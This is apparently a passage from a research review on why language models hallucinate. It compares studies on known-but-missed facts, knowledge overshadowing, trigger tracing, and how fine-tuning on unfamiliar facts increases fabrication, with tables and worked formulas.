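Another approach is to start with facts a model clearly knows and test whether it can still get them wrong. Simhi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* with three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using quiz questions from TriviaQA and search queries from Natural Questions.

A fact counted as known if all six of a model's answers were right, and as unknown if all six were wrong. The few questions in between (under 6%) were set aside. By this standard, each model knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

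They then asked the known questions again, putting a different text before them each time. One text asked for factual and precise answers. Another made a request in the voice of an invented character. A third told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a weak student named Bob who only needs to pass a test. The harshest gave three wrong answers to other questions, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues added prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

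| Text before the question | Known facts wrong, TriviaQA | Known facts wrong, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | 4–5% | 7–11% |
| Instruction to be factual | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Invented character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Story about Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Even a harmless prompt can make a model fail on a fact it had just produced six times in a row. Some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the instruction to be factual, because the original prompt contained three worked question-and-answer examples and all but the harshest of the new prompts contained one. The percentages could also understate the problem, because these are the facts that each model had stored most firmly.

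The errors depended on the model as well as the question. Among facts that two models both knew, only 9% to 16% of those missed by either model were missed by both. A single model's errors overlapped more between two kinds of prompt, at 29% to 47%.

Simhi and colleagues tested the labels "known" and "unknown" with a technique called steering. They recorded a model's internal vectors when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the vectors while the model was answering. This gives the model no new facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts.

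The difference supports the labels, but steering also corrected some answers about "unknown" facts. Steering may sometimes produce a right answer by luck, or the model may have stored some of these facts but not produced them in six tries with a single wording. The results of Calderon and colleagues make the second explanation likely.

### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models are often certain when they get a known fact wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next highest probability, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts counted as certain. *HACK* repeated the test with more natural prompts and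 found 9% to 43%.

These figures depend on the threshold for calling an answer "certain", which can be too strong a word. For Mistral-7B, the threshold was a probability of 0.5. Some errors will also fall on the wrong side of any threshold unless the measure separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The measures are internal, so they don't show how confidently the answer was worded.

The recurrence of confident errors across prompts is better evidence that they are real. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. The confident errors therefore seem to have a cause other than chance, and that cause can't be missing knowledge if the model really has the right answer.

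Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma-2-27B was no less confident in its errors than the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

### One right answer in many tries

Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each again in about ten rewordings, also varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gave the right answer, they classed the knowledge as accessible and called the error a semantic illusion. The name refers to a question that people readily get wrong: asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If no attempt gave the right answer and none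 hedged, Kim and colleagues classed the knowledge as inaccessible and called the error a confabulation.

When the models were not invited to abstain, 62% of their errors were accessible, meaning the models could produce the right answer to a question they had got wrong. Another 36% were not accessible.

Producing it once is weak evidence of having stored it, though. Suppose a model has no idea which of ten plausible answers is right and picks one at random each time. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

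$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so about two thirds of its pure guesses would count as accessible knowledge. Real guesses are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat a favoured answer, and many questions have more than ten plausible answers. But the worry is a serious one, because a typical accessible question got the right answer from only 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not contain hints, which rules out help from the wording but not luck.

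The same problem affects the experiments in which Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking turned off, it answered 2019, but the right year was 2018. A model that guessed recent years at random would almost certainly guess 2018 at least once in 100 tries. Comparing conditions is safer than counting successes, as long as one condition doesn't produce more varied guesses than the other.

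The classification predicts which errors existing methods can correct. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original question. Methods that measure the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the accessible errors they flagged but only 3.9% of the inaccessible ones, even though they detected about two-thirds of each kind.

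Of the methods tested, those that brought in outside knowledge helped most with inaccessible errors, but they succeeded on about 20% of these and did better on accessible errors.

This unequal success doesn't settle whether the accessible facts were stored. An answer that changes from wrong to right under one of ten rewordings will probably change under other disturbances too, including a correction method, whether the model is making an unstable guess or can half recall the fact.

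### Three meanings of "know"

These studies give very different answers for models of similar size. The figures in *HACK* suggest that about a tenth of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA with ordinary prompts concerned facts it knew, though the paper doesn't report this share. The model got wrong about 5% of the facts it knew, which is 3.4% of all the questions, and had no right answer to another 30.6%. The estimate leaves out the few questions that fell between knowing the answer and having no right answer.

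| What counts as having the fact | Models | Share of errors on facts the model had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six right answers out of six to one wording | Three models, 7–9 billion weights | 4–10% |
| Mostly right answers after the original passage | Gemma 3 12B, without thinking | 53% |
| At least one right answer among many variants | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | 62% |

Both the questions and the tests differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. But the definitions alone would produce a large difference. Suppose a model always gives a fact correctly after the original passage, but for only one in ten rewordings of a bare question. Calderon and colleagues would class the fact as stored, and so would Kim and colleagues. Simhi and colleagues would most likely get six wrong answers and label it unknown.

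No single test suits every purpose, because a model can know a fact to different degrees. It gives the right answer some probability under every prompt, high under some and very low under others, and each study uses a different criterion for counting the fact as known. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs a strict test, because a fact that the model produces only when the prompt includes 100 words of the right article is of little use.

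The knowledge-gap explanation calls for a generous test of whether a model has stored a fact, because success under a single favourable condition is enough to refute it, provided the model isn't guessing. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues comes closest. It gives the model the best available cue but requires most of the answers to be right, which excludes most lucky guesses. A control for answers inferred from the passage would make the test more convincing.

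On that test, missing knowledge explains only a minority of the errors that leading models make about Wikipedia facts. It explains a much larger share of small models' errors. Gemma 3 1B had not stored 85% of the facts, so the great majority of its wrong answers came from missing knowledge.

These studies only grade answers as right or wrong, so they don't show that a schema supplied the wrong ones. For example, Simhi and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the national animal of Greenland, first correctly answered the polar bear, but answered the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. The fox is plausible for an Arctic country, but a schema of the Arctic would suggest a polar bear at least as readily, so typicality alone can't explain why the model switched.

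## Where does the content of a fabricated answer come from?

The best evidence for reconstruction is that wrong answers follow patterns. When a model answers incorrectly, it often gives the correct answer to a more common question, and experimenters can produce more of these errors by changing only the text around a fact in the training data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe an error they call knowledge overshadowing. They asked OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are AI scientists but not women. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. The model may therefore have lacked the knowledge, so experiments that control the training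 text are more informative.

### Training on true statements only

Suppose the training text often contains "Happy New Year" and occasionally "Happy Groundhog Day". If the more common phrase influences the prediction more, the model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". It has then merged parts of two phrases into a wrong one, although the training text contained no errors.

The measure that Zhang and colleagues use counts only errors of this kind:

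$$R = \frac{\text{probability of the popular answer to the rarer question}}{\text{probability of the popular answer to the popular question}}$$

The division allows for models that haven't learned even the popular answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, relate $R$ to three quantities:

- Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of popular statements divided by the number of rarer ones.
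- Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token out of seven, so $L = 7$. In their illustration, the model answers "Kim Jong Un".
- Model size, $S$, is the number of weights.

They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that nothing learned elsewhere could interfere. The rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity,

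$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Length and size have formulas of the same form. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of $P$ adds the same number of percentage points.

We can check this against the 2024 experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on invented facts about where events took place, with 10 to 100 popular statements for every rarer one. The table compares the rates for two models with a straight line between each model's first and last results.

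| Popular statements per rarer one | Llama-2-7B | Straight line | GPT-J-6B | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

For Llama-2-7B, each doubling adds about 7 points, and the line is never more than a point off. For GPT-J-6B, the line is off by 7 to 9 points in the middle. The line also can't hold at every ratio, since it would reach 100% for Llama-2-7B at about 1,300 to 1. The law is therefore a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Even so, when the researchers used the constants from the random sequences to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, the predictions were off by an average of only 8.0% of the actual rate.

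In the fine-tuning sets that Zhang and colleagues describe, a single rarer statement appears beside 2, 5 or up to 100 popular ones. In one set, five unrelated events all have the location "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". The model tends to answer "Dubai" for the sixth as well. The Istanbul statement appears just as often in the training text whether there are five Dubai statements or a hundred, so the design is close to the experiment needed to separate the two explanations.

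Crowding could still cause a knowledge gap if the popular statements prevented the model from storing the rarer one. CoDA, a method from the same paper, gives some evidence on this. It compares the model's probabilities for the full question with its probabilities when one word is hidden. Take the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Bengio" has a probability of 0.6 whether or not "African" is visible, while another name rises from 0.005 to 0.05 when that word is visible. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is 0 for Bengio and about 2.3 for the other name, so CoDA chooses the other name.

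CoDA raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama-2-7B on the random-token questions from 20.8% to 46.8%. CoDA adds no facts to the model, and a model is unlikely to guess a random token correctly. So for about a third of the questions the model had got wrong, the right answer must have been in the weights in some form. The remaining errors could be gaps in the model's knowledge, or facts that CoDA failed to bring out.

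### Do larger models make more of these errors?

Zhang and colleagues report more overshadowing in larger models, the opposite of what one would expect if too little capacity caused these errors. This pattern also resembles developmental reversal, the finding that adults accept more critical lures than children do.

But the rise is uneven. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average rate for Pythia models was 77.3% with 160 million weights, between 78% and 79% for the next three sizes, and 82.1% with 2.8 billion. Four other models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights scored between 88.7% and 90.6%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. On the location task at 10 to 1, GPT-J-6B had a slightly lower rate than a Pythia model with 410 million weights.

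The comparison with children holds in one important respect, because in both cases one kind of error can grow while memory as a whole improves. Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma models stored more facts and recalled a larger share of them, which is compatible with a rise in overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models generalising more strongly. As evidence, they found more overshadowing when they increased weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights and usually helps a model generalise.

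The mechanism seems different, however. According to fuzzy-trace theory, young children make fewer errors because they connect the meanings of the words less. Random tokens have no meanings to connect, so a better understanding of the theme can't explain why larger models do worse on them. The size effect may also be specific to this kind of task. Cheng and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence placed before a factual question determined the top answer about a quarter of the time in Llama-3 models with both 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

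### Tracing an answer back to its trigger

In overshadowing experiments, researchers decide in advance which association will dominate. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a way to find the dominant association after an error has happened. They look for subsequences, which are any tokens from the prompt kept in their original order but not necessarily adjacent.

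In one of their examples, OLMo-7B has to complete a sentence about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". A right answer would be Elvis Crespo, but the model tends towards Elton John, who wasn't born there. Adding to the prompt that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John even more likely. This detail isn't evidence for him, but he wrote songs for the film, so its title often appears near his name.

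Sun and colleagues measure the strength of an association between a trigger $s$ and an output $o$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ appears, given that } s \text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ appears})}$$

If a name appears in 1 in 10,000 responses overall but in 1 in 100 when the prompt contains a certain trigger, that trigger multiplies the name's probability by 100. If triggers act independently, we can multiply their factors, so adding a second trigger with a factor of 10 would raise the probability to 1 in 10. This is only an approximation, because a third trigger with a factor of 20 would give a probability of 200%.

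On this account, a model gives the wrong answer when that answer's associations with the prompt add up to more than those of the right answer. Training makes this more likely for rare facts, because frequent triggers change the weights more.

The tracing method has three steps:

1. The program makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others whose vectors are similar.
2. It calculates how strongly each single token goes with the false output across the variants, and keeps the best 20.
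3. It extends each of these by one more token, again keeps the best 20, and repeats this to find longer triggers.

The researchers then put the trigger into new text, some fluent and some random, and checked whether the same false output came back. They used prompts from *HALoGEN* on topics such as biographies, references and computer code. With half of the original tokens kept, Llama-70B repeated the falsehood 46.5% of the time on average. Standard methods of choosing the tokens, which score each token's importance within the original prompt, reached at most 19.8%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

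The triggers can be trivial. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary, but the model instead summarised "Adam", a famous paper about training neural networks. A few fragments of the link triggered this answer, including part of the number that dates the linked paper to late 2014. The model still brought up "Adam" when the link had slightly different digits and the rest of the prompt was gibberish. It apparently defaulted to a well-known paper from about the right time.

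OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the origin of the triggers. They calculated how often documents containing a trigger also contained the false output, and this had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. Because the documents were around 4,000 tokens long, many triggers and false outputs that appeared together may have been unrelated, which if anything makes the correlation more impressive. It is still only a correlation, since nobody changed the training data to see whether the errors would change too.

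### The right kind of answer

An irrelevant sentence placed before a question can change a model's answer to another of the same type. When Cheng and colleagues put a sentence about the Honda Civic before a question about a language, the answer changed to Japanese. If models only repeated words that often appear together, the sentence should have made them more likely to answer with car words. When the question was which continent Alpha Island belongs to, the answer was Asia after a sentence about the Indo-Greek Kingdom and Europe after one about a Swiss legislature.

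Researchers hypothesise that the model works out what class of thing the question calls for, such as a language, and combines it with some feature of the prompt, such as Honda's country. Of the 500 new candidate answers they examined, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the irrelevant sentence in the prompt, and 71.0% both used such a feature and belonged to the right class.

These changes are easy to miss if one looks only at accuracy. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 47.2% to 43.1% but changed 38.3% of its answers. Most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right.

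Cheng and colleagues also examined the vectors that a model passes through its series of layers. Researchers can convert the vectors at any layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For one language question, the top word was mostly "languages" up to the 23rd layer, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the very end. Averages over many prompts showed the same shift from a class to a particular member of it.

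They also found two competing pathways, one carrying information from the question and the other from the irrelevant sentence. To test this, they took 1,000 cases in which the model had based its answer on the irrelevant sentence and stopped it from using that sentence at two important layers. In 465 of them, the answer changed to one based on the question. Blocking two random layers had a much smaller effect on the probabilities. The competition between the pathways therefore influences the answer, although more than half of the answers didn't change.

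Simple associations could also produce an answer of the right class if they add up as Sun and colleagues suggest. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Candidate | Support from "original language" | Support from "Honda" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Japanese | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 4 | 4 |

"Japanese" scores highest because both parts of the prompt support it, and no step in the calculation identifies a class. The evidence that models do represent the class comes from the layer-by-layer results. They show that "languages" appears before "Japanese", but not that the model needs the class to arrive at "Japanese". The blocking experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because it interfered with information from the irrelevant sentence and not with the class.

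### Choosing wrongly with the facts at hand

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make such errors even when they have the relevant information. Its theory treats an answer as the product of competing paths. Each path combines a key, which is a noticeable feature of the prompt, with a task, which is what the model retrieves in response. Suppose the prompt describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as options. "Special relativity" is a key that usually leads to Einstein, so the model may choose him despite the "not".

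Before the model takes account of the details of the prompt, each path has a weight $\pi(k, t)$ equal to its frequency in the training text. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(\text{shortcut key, shortcut task})}{\pi(\text{right key, right task})}$$

so the more frequent path wins. But one of the assumptions is that the content of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which makes the conclusion nearly automatic. A more general version in the appendix lets the prompt strengthen or weaken any path by up to a factor of $B$. The shortcut is then certain to receive more weight only if it is more than $B^2$ times as frequent. If $B$ is 10, that means more than 100 times. The theory shows how a frequent association could beat a relevant fact, but it doesn't predict which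 questions this will happen on.

The experiments are more persuasive. For Scientist QA, the researchers paired scientists with similar Wikipedia-linked profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Einstein and Edward Witten, and the added fact is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers give the model both names and have it choose one. In separate conversations, they also ask it two yes-or-no questions, whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

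| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts known | Share of errors with both facts known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
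| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, most of the errors were on questions where the model had both facts right. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models can therefore compare two people when the prompt contains the facts.

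Few of the "known" facts can be lucky guesses, even though yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. One of the two correct answers is always "yes" and the other "no", so a model that guesses "yes" 70% of the time will get both right 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and both wrong equally often. DeepSeek without reasoning got both wrong on only 51 of the 2,925 questions, so pure guessing should explain only about 51 of the 1,741 questions on which it got both right. And a model that knew just one of the facts could still have chosen correctly, because only one of the scientists fits.

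Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for many of these errors. It is less clear whether frequent associations cause them. Hu and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, that models choose the more famous name, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and 13.5% otherwise. They conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific link, such as one between a scientist and an award. That is possible, but they couldn't measure how often such links appear in the models' training data. The models might also be bad at using negative clues. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, negation produced some of the highest overshadowing rates, including 83.0% for Llama-2-7B at a ratio of 100 to 1.

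Scientist QA also gives the model the wrong answer as one of two options. It shows that a model can fail to choose a fact it has learned, but not how a model generates a false name or date on its own.

The other dataset, Real-Life Constrained QA, puts the necessary information in the prompt. In Hu and colleagues' motivating example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The researchers had GPT write 500 practical questions with a tempting wrong option, based on a large collection of human word associations much like those Deese used to explain false recall. DeepSeek without reasoning chose the wrong option 36.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% for Claude, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini.

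### Association or schema?

Saying that a model uses a schema in Bartlett's sense is a stronger claim than saying that it follows associations. Someone with a schema for racing careers knows that racers are born, take up the sport as young adults and retire later, and can apply that knowledge to a racer they have never heard of.

Most of the evidence can be explained without schemas. Overshadowing occurs even with random tokens, for which nobody could have a schema. The triggers that Sun and colleagues found include fragments of a link. Even the answer that Freddie Frith was born in London could come from frequency alone, since "English" and "born in" would both make London more likely.

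The car wash question is evidence against the use of a schema, because even a basic schema for car washes includes the car being there. The models that recommended walking seem to have relied on the link between short distances and walking rather than on how a car wash works. They probably have the relevant knowledge, but it didn't determine the answer.

The results of Cheng and colleagues are the hardest to explain by association alone. If the model represents "a language goes here" before it chooses a language, it has an empty slot that only certain things can fill, which is one part of a schema. But a schema also has relations between slots, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test for these because they asked the model for one answer at a time.

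Longer fabrications are a better place to look for these relations. The two false dates in Frith's biography fit each other, but a model could have picked this up from many biographies that mention a birth around 1929 and a debut around 1951, so one example proves little. An experimenter could test this by training a model on invented people who all enter a profession at an age that isn't already typical, such as 14, leaving out everyone born in certain years. If the model then says that a new person born in one of those years started 14 years later, it must have learned the relation, because it has never seen those two years together in such a biography. None of the studies discussed here ran a test like this.

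So "schema-driven" overstates what researchers have shown so far. "Frequency-weighted association", with some sensitivity to the kind of answer required, describes nearly all of it.

### Patterned answers when the fact is missing

A typical wrong answer doesn't show that the model had stored the right one. If a model has never stored Frith's birthplace and doesn't abstain, it will draw a place name from common associations. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a default answer.

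The framework of Sun and colleagues allows for fabrication in two ways. When a strong association overrides a weaker one, the right answer may well be in the weights. When the fact is very rare, no part of the prompt is strongly linked to either the right or the wrong answer, and a slight preference or chance determines the output. The output can look equally plausible in both cases.

People also produce patterned answers when they don't know something. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. The wrong answers usually had the right vocabulary and form. Asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with the same value, the person described a way to divide a query among several machines. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, they described the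 correction of badly folded proteins, a topic from a neighbouring part of biology.

Marín's dataset comes from one person who had to write something for every question, so we can infer little from it about how often people do this. But it is enough to show that a knowledge gap and reconstruction can together produce a single answer.

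## Why does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increase fabrication?

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models. Some of those answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, and several researchers suspected that this teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* and found that a model that learns new facts this way starts to make mistakes about facts it already knew. These errors are a good test of the two explanations because the researchers had checked beforehand which questions the model could answer.

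### Slow learning, then damage

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token, along with 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four levels.

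| Level | How the model does | Example | Share of facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Top answer right with every prompt | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District (sometimes "Belmopan") | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some sampled answers | Scott McGrew is a journalist (also "actor", "musician") | 17% |
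| Unknown | Never right | Benedict is in Hubbard County ("Texas", "Louisiana") | 36% |

"Unknown" here means that the model failed 170 times, although some of these facts might still pass the original-passage test of Calderon and colleagues.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested it on other questions. They treated wrong answers as fabrications, which is reasonable because the training didn't teach the model to abstain.

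The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned more of the unknown facts.

A larger share of unknown facts also leaves fewer known facts to learn from, which might have caused the fall. To check, the researchers removed the unknown facts without replacing them. This made almost no difference at the peak. After 50 passes, though, the models trained with unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. So the unknown facts did harm only once the model had learned them, and stopping early avoided most of that harm.

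The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times \frac{\text{known facts learned}}{\text{all training facts}} - 8.3 \times \frac{\text{unknown facts learned}}{\text{all training facts}}$$

If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. (Accuracy is low throughout because the test includes many facts the model never knew.)

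The damage is easier to see in the facts the model knew best. After 50 passes over a training set of only unknown facts, the model got 55.8% of the highly known test facts right, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. After training for as long on highly known facts, it got 98.4% right.

### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a fine-tuned model does with questions it can't answer. They propose that the model learns to make an intelligent "blind guess". When it can't connect unfamiliar training questions to their answers, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have.

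Suppose a training set contains unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, and the right answer is B for half of them and C for the rest. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4 has an average penalty of ln 4 (about 1.39). If it gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each, the penalty drops to ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore rewards this shift even though the model has learned no facts.

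Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split between B and C. On familiar test questions the model favoured the right letter, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly over all four letters, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

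The same method can change the default to "I don't know". On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A third model, used as a control, was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random. How often it said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar the question was.

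They found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right earned on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was better for any probability $p$ of being correct above zero, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. With no penalty for abstaining, guessing was worthwhile only if $p$ was above 0.6, and the model abstained.

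Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and long training no longer reduced that accuracy. However, it correctly answered only about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% before.

Kang and colleagues' results concern questions the model couldn't answer even before fine-tuning, so they don't explain why fine-tuning makes a model lose facts it had learned.

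### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare three explanations:

- The model learns a habit of answering regardless of what it knows, because every training example rewards an answer. The damage should then be similar for any set of unknown facts of the same size, whatever the facts look like.
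- The new facts use up capacity that old facts need. The damage should then affect all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new ones.
- The new facts interfere with similar old ones, because changing the weights for one name also changes the answers for names with similar vectors. The damage should then be worst for facts about things that resemble the new ones.

More than one of these could be true.

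Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the loss in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy reached 93% within one or two passes through the training data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 85–86% accuracy when trained with unknown facts and 95–97% when trained without them.

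The model lost more accuracy when it learned more of the unknown facts. When training changed only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the test facts. When training changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, it learned 94% of the unknown facts and its accuracy fell to 78.2%.

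### A million invented towns

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned each one to a random real country. In one condition, the places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in. In both conditions, the model learned all the new facts and still got at least 90% of the known training facts right.

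Fine-tuning on a million places with name-like names lowered accuracy on known facts about real places by 39 points, compared with no more than 4 points when the places had identifiers instead. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels hardly changed either figure, so the damage depended on the names of the places and not on the answers.

This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation. A million facts about identifiers should take up about as much room as a million facts about name-like places, yet the model stored the identifier facts with little loss.

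The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Average similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss on known facts |
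| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Full name-like string | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose steadily with the overlap, as the interference explanation predicts. This loss resembles the false recognition of unlisted words close to many listed ones, except that here the errors concern facts stored in the model's weights.

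The case against the habit explanation is a little weaker. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a place name, so it could learn to guess only when a question contains an identifier, which would do little harm to its answers about real cities. Names that look partly like identifiers would carry the habit over to real cities to some extent, which could also produce the pattern in the table. But a habit that spreads according to the similarity of names is hard to distinguish from interference. The experiment does rule out a general habit that affects all questions equally.

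### How Bergadena could move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of overlap with an associative memory. In this simplified picture of a language model, each place $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each country $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory stores a fact by adding the product of the two vectors to a grid of numbers, $W$. With $a(z)$ for the country stored with place $z$,

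$$W = \sum_z u_{a(z)} k_z^\top$$

When someone asks about place $x$, the score of country $y$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x = \sum_z \langle u_y, u_{a(z)} \rangle \, \langle k_z, k_x \rangle$$

and the model answers with the highest-scoring country. The angle brackets stand for the overlap of two vectors, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. Every stored place therefore contributes to the score for Milan, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with Milan's.

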